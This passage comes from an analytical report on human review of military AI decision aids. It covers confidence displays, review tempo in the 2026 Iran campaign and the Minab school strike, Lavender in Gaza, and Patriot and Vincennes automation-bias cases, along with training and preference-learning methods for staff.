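The labels might have helped more if students had accepted every highly confident recommendation and worked out the others for themselves. Students in this group had chosen correctly on 82% of practice missions. If they had matched that rate on the recommendations they worked out themselves, they would have been right about 86% of the time overall, compared with the roughly 83% they reached with labels and low transparency. However, they would also have accepted every highly confident recommendation that was wrong.

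A confidence display also needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. If software is right 66% of the time and reports "66% confident" for every answer, its scores are correct on average but don't show which answers to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With better separation, more participants outperformed both the AI and their own unaided score. An army buying such software should therefore test its confidence scores as well as its accuracy.

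Trust is the wrong measure of whether an uncertainty display succeeds, because a good display should lower trust in some cases. The flat trust ratings in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* could therefore reflect either a useful display or a useless one.

### Showing sensors that disagree

A single confidence score can also hide the reason for doubt. Suppose software averages readings from three sensors and tells a pilot there is a 60% chance that an aircraft is hostile. If all three sensors read 60%, she needs better data. If two read 90% and the third reads zero, she should ask whether one of them is faulty or jammed. She might know that the enemy jammed the third sensor an hour ago, information the software doesn't have.

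*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025) proposes a cockpit display that would show a pilot when sensors disagree. The display uses subjective logic, which divides each sensor's evidence into belief, disbelief and ignorance. A sensor with strong evidence on both sides then looks different from one that has detected almost nothing, even though a single score might put both at 50%. In one example, the combined evidence points to an enemy aircraft, but one sensor also provides some evidence that the aircraft is neutral. The pilot can then decide which sensors to rely on or look for more information.

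This gives the pilot something specific to check, which makes it more promising than a general statement of confidence. But Couch and Miller do not report a test with users. In the vehicle experiment, students with the detailed graph still accepted 27% of the wrong recommendations, so it isn't safe to assume that people will notice what a display shows.

### Asking for the person's view first

The third remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the software's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out that this gives researchers a good way to measure the software's influence, because they can count how often people change their minds. Supporters also hope that people who have already thought about the case will be harder to mislead.

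In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified people in a simulation as enemies or civilian allies, then heard a robot's opinion and could change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, yet accuracy fell by about 20% between participants' first and final answers. Participants showed some resistance to the bad advice, but not enough to prevent this drop. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian than of an enemy, and more willing to change their minds when their first answer had been wrong.

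*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for keeping the person's first answer and combining it with the AI's independent judgement, instead of giving the person AI advice. Berger and colleagues describe the benefit of statistical combination as well documented. Suppose an officer and the software each classify vehicles as launchers or lorries, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on the right answer in 64% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 4% and disagree in 32%. If a second officer, who is also right 80% of the time, settles the disagreements without seeing either answer, overall accuracy is 64% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 90%.

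This remedy has the strongest support of the three, though the evidence does not come from military staffs. It takes a second officer's time in about a third of cases. It works less well if the officer and the software rely on the same old report, because nobody will review a mistake they share. It suits questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, much better than open questions, such as how to cross a river.

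### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test serving planners on cases with known answers. Three groups would use the same software. The first would see only its recommendations, and the second would also see real explanations. In place of those explanations, the third would see equally long and fluent text with no useful content, such as the recommendation restated in more impressive words. A fourth group would work without the software as a baseline.

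The empty explanations are the important addition because if they raised acceptance as much as the real ones, the real ones would be working by persuasion. The results would support the third view if planners with real explanations rejected more of the wrong recommendations than the other two groups with software did, and accepted at least as many of the right ones. Before the experiment, commanders should state how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one, so that nobody can choose the ratio afterwards to suit the results.

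Such a test has to be large because only a minority of recommendations are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of wrong recommendations that planners reject, researchers would need about 290 wrong recommendations in each group. If one recommendation in five is wrong, that means about 1,450 recommendations per group, or nearly 50 per planner in a group of 30. The real number would be higher, because these figures treat every decision as independent and decisions by the same planner tend to resemble each other.

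Half of the planners in each group should also learn the correct answer after each case. None of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed varied whether participants got this feedback. If explanations helped only the planners who got it, adding explanations to software would do little good in a headquarters where nobody learns how the rejected plan would have turned out.

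## Can people review machine output at operational speed?

An explanation helps only someone who has time to read it. In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. A person reading all of one system's solutions in that hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. At a more realistic 30 seconds, that person could read 120, and reading them all would take about 50 people.

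At operational speed, a reviewer can read only the top six of the 300 or so solutions to each problem, so the ranking rule largely determines which plan is chosen. If the rule gives civilian safety slightly too little weight, the plan the commander would have preferred may be ranked 40th, and she won't find it however carefully she reads the first six.

A reviewer can still usefully check what the plans have in common. If all 300 assume that a creek bed is passable, one call to a patrol tests that assumption for every plan. She can also shift the weights slightly to see whether the top plan changes, or read a random sample of the rejected plans. If one in ten of the rejected plans would have suited the commander better than anything in the top six, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But 30 plans take 15 minutes to read, so even if she did nothing else,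 she could do this for only four of the hour's 20 problems.

Plans are an easier case than targeting recommendations, because the only harm from an unread plan is the loss of a good idea. Targeting staff may act on hundreds of recommendations in a day, and any error they miss can lead to a mistaken strike.

### The tempo of the campaign against Iran

The largest known test of AI-supported targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the American part under the name Operation Epic Fury. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) cites The Washington Post as reporting that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (72news.ru, 2026) relays Pentagon figures, published by The Atlantic,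 that put the total at 13,000 within weeks. By comparison, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on one night in February 2024, according to Airwars. US Central Command said it had identified those targets with help from machine learning.

Central Command used the Maven Smart System in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the software at a conference held by its maker, Palantir. He said it combined radar, satellite, drone and intercept data into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

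Accounts differ on how far the software also chose targets. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. An officer who receives a ranked target with a legal justification has to find a reason to reject it, rather than build the case for a strike from a point of interest.

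Each target can get more than 86 seconds of review even when there is one strike every 86 seconds, because many people can work in parallel and staff can study a fixed site months before a war. The table shows how many people it would take to review 1,000 targets in one 12-hour shift.

| Time per target | Total work | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 14 |
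| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |

Checking the first day's targets properly would have required either a large staff or an early start. A command that runs an air war could find 42 qualified people, so the tempo alone does not prove that proper checking was impossible.

### What people had to check

An attacker's legal duty is the same whatever software it uses. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. What counts as "feasible" is open to argument. A crew that believes it is under attack has very little time to check. The crews of Patriot batteries and the USS Vincennes held that belief mistakenly when they shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. A command that chooses to hit 1,000 targets in a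 day is in a weaker position to argue that it lacked time, because otherwise an army could reduce its duty to verify targets by choosing to attack faster.

The Pentagon had also set up civilian-harm teams, which worked with commanders to confirm that targets were military sites and helped draw up "no strike" lists of schools and religious sites, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. The policy behind the teams called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, and about 200 people worked on it, ProPublica reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by 90%, according to WBHM, which would have left about 20 people if the cut applied evenly to the 200.

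The time people spent on each target in Iran is not public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when, but his statement does not cover what they looked at. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether any use of AI in choosing targets is "subject to human review and at what point." Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reproduces their letter.

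### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

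No published official inquiry has attributed the Minab strike to AI. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead run from 168 to about 180. As reported, the mission's finding concerns whether the attack was lawful, not what part software played in it. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, which Cooper said on 19 May was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Senators demanded the findings in July, but by 22 November the Pentagon had still given no cause for the strike.

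Everything else about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. Reuters first reported on 5 March that the initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Six days later The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building as military when it reached Central Command. Officials told the newspaper they thought the error was an ordinary human one and unlikely to have been caused by new technology.

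Later accounts traced the mistake further back. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's reconstruction of the inquiry, which says an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times.

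Bloomberg's sources also described a larger role for AI than the March reports had. They said Maven included the school's site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff relied on the software too heavily, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

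Critics disagree about what to blame for the strike. Wes Bryant, who was the Pentagon's senior adviser on precision warfare and civilian harm until last year, called it a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards" in The Intercept (2026). That criticism faults the people who ran the process, whether or not they used AI.

If the press accounts are right, a list drawn up by hand from the same database could also have included the school. AI might still have contributed by allowing a list too long for the staff to check, and by leading them to believe that something else was checking it. Some of the staff expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, but Palantir says Maven was not meant to do that. If both accounts are accurate, nobody was checking for stale intelligence.

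More time would not necessarily have helped, because an officer who compared a recommendation with the database it came from would have found that they matched, whether she took 20 seconds or two hours. To catch an error in the database, she would have needed a second source, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website. Spending ten minutes per target on that search would have occupied 14 people for one shift.

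The accuracy figures that critics often cite for Maven probably have little to do with Minab. According to Pentagon data from 2024, repeated by Air Force Times, the software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Those figures are old and measure how well software recognises things in images, whereas at Minab, by all accounts so far, the false label was already in the database.

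### The hearing of 16 September

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military uses of AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

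The critics' strongest argument concerns the headline's word "authenticate." An officer can approve a target with one click, but to authenticate it she has to find out whether the building is still what the database lists it as, which may mean ordering a new image or telephoning an analyst. Software that drafts targets faster doesn't speed up these checks. As the list grows, officers can keep up with approvals while falling behind on authentication, and a record of approvals won't show the difference.

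Nobody from the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic was on the witness list, so the defenders' case comes from statements made elsewhere. They argue first that AI gives people more time to think. Cooper said in March that these tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". AI could well give more time to think to an analyst who no longer spends her morning searching for the right image. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

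If the number of targets rises, analysts may have no extra time for checking, even when software saves them work on each target. Suppose 20 analysts work 12 hours each, or 240 hours in all. They would have about 169 minutes per target for 85 targets, but only about 14 minutes for 1,000. The software would have to save more than two and a half hours per target just to leave them as much time to check each one as before.

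Defenders also point out that people still decide. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person made the final call on Minab, though this was his own assessment. The critics mostly accept this but object that the person may have had no real chance to decide otherwise. The defenders' statements do not address that objection.

Their best argument is that people caused the known failures. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people and stale data that people had curated. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, expressed a similar view to Military Times. If they are right, better software might have prevented the strike. Palantir has since built tools that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it,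 according to Bloomberg's source. A War on the Rocks article urges allied governments to go further, arguing that they can't keep their present model of oversight at machine speed and should use the same technology to help redesign it.

Such a tool could read every analyst's note on every site, which no staff could do in a day. But it would have missed the 2019 note if it searched only the main database. It could also repeat the problem Bloomberg's sources described, because officers who know a checking tool exists have another reason not to check for themselves.

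### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for review time comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Officers mostly used the time to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no female members.

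The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

The two accounts disagree about what the software is, but they disagree less about the review than they first appear to. The military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if analysts under pressure cut the examination short. No independent body has published an audit that would show how often they did. The officers spoke anonymously about their own units, so a 20-second review may not have been typical of the whole army.

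If the figure is right, the check was too short, and it also tested for the wrong thing. The officers said an earlier check of a few hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would be mistakes. Checking that the target is a man would catch almost none of them, since a policeman or a male aid worker with the same name as a fighter would pass. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each name could have looked for evidence of what the man did. Reviewing all 37,000 this way would have taken about 12,300 hours, or 34 people working 12-hour days for a month, which a large intelligence service could have staffed.

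The comparison with Iran is limited. Lavender reportedly rated people, who move and share names, while Maven's list for the first day included fixed sites. Twenty seconds is one officer's estimate of his own review time, whereas Bloomberg's "minutes" refers to the time taken to compile a list. In both cases, though, the reported weakness was that reviewers had little information beyond the machine's own data.

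### Ways to slow down, and their price

Armies could require slower approval for some kinds of target. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. Deciding which targets need slower approval is difficult. A rule for sites near schools would have failed at Minab if the targeting database did not list the school. A rule based on the age of the evidence would be safer. For example, it could hold any fixed target that nobody has checked against new imagery within the past year. If that rule held 150 of 1,000 targets and each took one person two hours to check, 25 people could review them in a 12-hour shift. These checks would delay strikes, which matters most when a target is about to move.

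Another option is to review a sample. This works for plans, where the aim is to learn whether the ranking rule is sound, but it is a poor safeguard for strikes. If one of 1,000 targets is a school, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 10% chance of seeing it. Even if she finds no mistakes among the 100, the other 900 could plausibly contain up to 28. Sampling can also lead people to stop checking the rest. According to the officers, the 90% result for Lavender led the army to let them adopt its lists without thoroughly checking each name.

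A commander could also limit the number of targets to what her reviewers can handle. Ten reviewers who each work 12 hours and spend 30 minutes per target can clear 240 a day. If she wants 1,000, she has to find more reviewers or wait. This is the most reliable option because it protects review time directly, but it also has the greatest military disadvantage. Missile launchers left standing on the first night can fire on the second, and the people they kill will include some of her own. She could reduce this disadvantage by applying the limit only to buildings, which will usually still be there the next day, even if the people and equipment inside have left, whereas a launcher may be gone in three minutes.

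The remaining option is to set the intent earlier, as proponents of the first view recommend, so that the software never proposes what the commander would reject. This adds almost no work during the operation. But the rule "never strike a school" would not have protected this school, because the software's data listed it as a military site. Earlier limits do more good when they concern evidence, such as a rule that no building goes on the list without two independent sources on its present use. Such a rule would also remove some real military targets that lack a second source, and the commander would have to accept that loss in advance.

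War on the Rocks points to another problem with speed that none of these rules covers. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or turn a town against the troops based nearby. The policy judgement depends on current politics as well as the target, so staff can't do much of it months ahead.

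### Records that would settle the dispute

Either side could be right about a particular headquarters, and three kinds of records would show which. The first is a record of how long each reviewer spent on each target and which sources they opened. An average would hide rushed reviews. If 900 reviews took ten seconds each and 100 took an hour each, the average would be just over six minutes.

The second is the rejection rate. A 1% rate could mean that the list is excellent or that reviewers are approving whatever appears. The third record, the number of errors found later, helps distinguish these cases. Suppose reviewers reject 6% of targets when they see 10 an hour and 1% when they see 60 an hour. A second team then checks both lists with plenty of time and without knowing the first team's decisions, and finds that 6% of the targets on each list were wrong. At the faster pace, the reviewers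 would have missed at least five in every six mistakes. If the second team found only 1% wrong in the faster list, the defenders would be right that speed had done no harm.

Armies could collect such figures in peacetime exercises. They could add targets with known faults to the list, such as a clinic that an old record labels as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch as the pace rises. Airports already test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. Commanders could then base their limit on volume on the pace at which the catch rate starts to fall, rather than on a guess.

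For real operations, the records would have to reach someone outside the chain of command. Mackiewicz proposes independent boards to investigate every failure that involves AI. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for lawmakers to ask Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. A good first request would be for review times and rejection rates from the first 24 hours of Epic Fury, which could be released as totals without revealing any targets.

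## What can training supply?

More time for review helps only if reviewers know where the software tends to fail. Some of the staff who handled the Minab target reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. More review time would not have corrected that belief, but an hour of instruction might have.

Training can help people who misuse software because they misunderstand it, but it won't keep anyone alert for hours beside a machine that is nearly always right. To address that problem, the army has to change the machine or the job. Giving the software instructions and judging what it returns are also separate skills. Staff need both, and practice in one may do little to improve the other.

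### Two air defence systems

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, however, reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

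In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat the shootdown as algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. CSET's account differs slightly, suggesting that the crew never took the information in. A crew that sees the correct altitude but disbelieves it needs to learn when to trust the system, while one that misses it needs a better display or practice in passing information under stress.

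The Navy's research programme after the shootdown, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), worked on both displays and training through the 1990s. One of its ideas was to teach crews to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty tested this in *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999). They taught teams to recognise signs of stress and respond by volunteering information, while leaders gave short, regular summaries of the situation. In simulated missions, these teams did better than teams without the training. On the Vincennes, an operator with this habit might have called out "climbing" without being asked.

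Craig Johnson and colleagues tried a similar approach with machines in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2023). Thirty teams of three flew a simulated drone, and one member of each team was a research assistant playing an AI. Some teams practised coordination, others learned when to trust the AI, and the rest had control training. The researchers then made the equipment and the "AI" fail during missions. Teams that had practised coordination volunteered more information for each request, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the AI's failures. The number of failures overcome is a more useful measure than trust. However, each group had only about ten teams, and a person playing an AI may respond to teammates more flexibly than software would.

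The Army made nearly the opposite mistake with Patriot, its air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the second loss. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor found no enemy missile where the track had been and homed in on the F-18.

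Hawley had warned of such accidents in 1992. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army cut its crews' training and experience. It drilled them in procedures until they qualified for duty and taught them to trust the system. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. These crews could approve or stop a launch, but they had little practice recognizing when the system was wrong.

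CSET contrasts this with Navy practice. Aegis operators can turn on automatic identification, warnings and firing separately, whereas Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode mostly all or nothing. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on Aegis, and a 1991 Navy manual warns them that identification equipment may fail. The comparison is weak evidence that the Navy trained its people better, because each service had a disaster. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. Patriot crews also faced ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to check.

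By 2017 the Army had improved its training. The Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added cases like those of 2003 to its courses, and taught trainees to question how the system classified a track. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left the job before they became proficient. In operational tests, similar errors recurred when events did not go as expected.

Hawley doubts that longer courses would be enough. A general once asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers sustained vigilance unrealistic, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. The F-18 case was easier to prevent, because a battalion that rehearsed the "ready" order in automatic mode would have seen the launcher fire during the rehearsal.

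### Practising orders

Staff could use the same sort of rehearsal to learn how to instruct planning software:

1. An officer writes the goal, the limits and the exceptions, and the software drafts a plan.
2. She compares the plan with what she meant.
3. An instructor changes one fact. The ford floods, for instance, or refugees fill the road.
4. The software plans again. If the result surprises her, she works out which instruction was missing or ambiguous, rewrites the order and repeats the test.

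At the river, the officer could protect the pumping station by adding a rule against cutting off the town's water. The instructor could then put an enemy mortar beside the station, and she would have to decide whether the rule has an exception. Software that drafts a plan in under a minute would let her try 20 versions in an afternoon, far more than a human staff could plan.

Trainees can also learn the wrong lessons from rehearsal. After 20 scenarios from one instructor, a trainee may have an order that suits little beyond his scenarios, so the final test should use cases that neither of them has seen. She may also learn phrases that happen to work with one version of the software. Habits such as stating the purpose, ranking the limits and naming exceptions are more likely to remain useful after an update.

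Getting to know a particular commander takes longer. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), written for the US Army, says that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time, and that soldiers in the best small units can recognize each other in the dark by silhouette and gait. It advises the Army to prepare for obstacles in pairing soldiers with AI, and predicts that civilian methods will need substantial adaptation. The comparison with small units is a reason to keep people and tools together for longer than the Army kept its Patriot crews together.

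### Meeting the machine's mistakes

People need to know where software fails to use it well, but there is disagreement about how they learn this. James Ryseff, an analyst at RAND, argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) that they learn it the way they learn a colleague's habits, by working together repeatedly under realistic conditions. He would put prototypes into exercises now, with precautions such as a minimum distance between robotic vehicles and soldiers on foot. He has little faith in explanations, which he thinks make people defer to AI without becoming more accurate. Experiments on transparent displays have had more mixed results than his view suggests, and explanations can be used alongside practice.

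Practice can also teach people to stop checking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that often halted with an unexplained error message and prompted its operator to press P to proceed. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly with no ill effect, and learned that the messages didn't matter. When a real fault occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and gave the patient repeated overdoses.

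An exercise in which the software is always right could have the same effect. If software is wrong once in 100 cases, an officer who sees 50 cases has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes. Operators in the Air Force's DASH experiments came to trust the tools more as they used them, but people can become comfortable with a tool without learning its limits. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

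Instructors therefore have to add mistakes, but if they add them at random to ten of the 50 cases, trainees may expect a 20% error rate in the field and reject good advice. It would be better to tell trainees the true rate and tie the mistakes to conditions they can recognise, such as cloud in front of an infrared sensor or a target record more than a year old. Hawley similarly wants training built on "tough cases" that stretch trainees' understanding of the system.

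### Does knowing about AI help?

General knowledge of AI may protect people less than knowledge of one system's faults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds under time pressure. In most test rounds they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

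In a statistical model of the results, people with the least AI background switched their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On that reading, a short course could do harm by making cautious soldiers overconfident without teaching them enough to get past it.

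The evidence that switching falls at the highest background scores is thin. The 16% appears to be the model's value for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the data was 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19%. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The figures also combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so switching wasn't always a mistake. The study compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show what happens when somebody takes a course.

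However, another study found that people with higher AI literacy were more likely to overestimate their own competence, according to RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* quotes a researcher's suggestion that AI should ask users to explain their reasoning, which would make them test what they think they know. An AI might ask a planner, "Which report makes you think the bank is firm?"

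Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table's middle rows cover the easier test rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
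| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same mistake as a share of wrong advice, adjusted for differences between people | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Switched after advice from a "well tested" source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched after advice from a source "still undergoing testing" | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing, even with feedback and no time limit, so some participants may have paid little attention. Once the analysis controlled for who was a cadet, AI background did not predict mistakes, so the general knowledge of AI that the researchers measured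 does not seem to be what protected the cadets.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of rounds with AI advice, but this measure can't show whether training made cadets too sceptical. If about half the advice was right, as random assignment implies, the cadets were counted as rejecting about 229 of 258 correct recommendations, or 89%. People who classified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice would usually have chosen the right answer before seeing the advice. The count therefore probably includes many cadets who were right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer.

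The last two rows show that the cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was, while the public hardly did. This habit is sensible in real operations if the tests resembled the operation. In this experiment, however, advisers labelled well tested were right no more often than the others.

### Teaching the software about the staff

Training usually changes the person to suit the machine, but developers can also do the reverse. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, interviewed eight developers and future users of MACHINA, software that schedules telescopes to track satellites. They asked experienced operators how they anticipate events and when they have had to improvise, then turned the answers into design requirements. MACHINA was still in beta testing, so its developers could still change it before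 it entered service. Hawley notes that the Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start and then moves in one direction through development, testing and use, which makes such changes harder.

Interactive machine learning lets software adjust to feedback while people use it. In a US Army research agenda, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) list several ways staff can give that feedback: they can give instructions, demonstrate what they want, correct a proposed action, rate a plan or say which of two plans they prefer.

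The last of these is the easiest to follow step by step. Take the river brigade's plans, A and B, with weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.3 for force protection and 0.2 for civilian safety. Plan A scores 6.8 and plan B 6.2. A common formula turns this gap into the chance that the commander will prefer B:

> P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(6.2 − 6.8)) = 0.35

If she picks B, the software has partly mispredicted her and adjusts each weight:

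> new weight = old weight + 0.02 × (1 − P(B)) × (B's score on that criterion − A's score)

The 0.02 sets how fast the machine learns. B scores 5 for speed and A scores 9, so the weight for speed falls by about 0.05. The process then repeats with the new weights.

| | Speed | Force protection | Civilian safety | Leading plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A, by 0.60 |
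| After she picks B once | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 | A, by 0.14 |
| After she picks B twice | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.29 | B, by 0.25 |

After two choices, the software ranks B first without anyone typing in a number. But it has also raised the weight for force protection, because B is better on that criterion too. If she chose B only because it was safer for the town, the new weight misrepresents her priorities, and the software may later recommend a plan that protects the brigade by putting the town at greater risk. A pair of plans that differed only in speed and civilian safety would have avoided this. Staff who teach software by choosing between plans therefore need some training in which comparisons to ask for and when to give a reason.

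Software in a headquarters would also learn from many people. Madison and colleagues observe that most methods learn from one person or treat a group's feedback as if it came from one. If eight planners prefer a crossing and the engineer officer rejects it because the bank is mud, training on the majority's preference would teach the software to ignore her. Madison and colleagues suggest weighting people's feedback by expertise, but they list conflicting feedback and critical information from a minority among the unsolved problems.

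They also hope such software would preserve knowledge when staff rotate. A new commander could then learn which fords flood in spring, but it would be a problem if she also inherited her predecessor's view of how much the town matters. A display that separated learned facts from learned preferences would let her keep the facts and reset the preferences. In 2024, Madison and colleagues expected small applications within five years and advanced systems by 2040. Their paper is a research plan and reports no trials with a staff.

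### Skills that fade

Even good training wears off if software does the work afterwards. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

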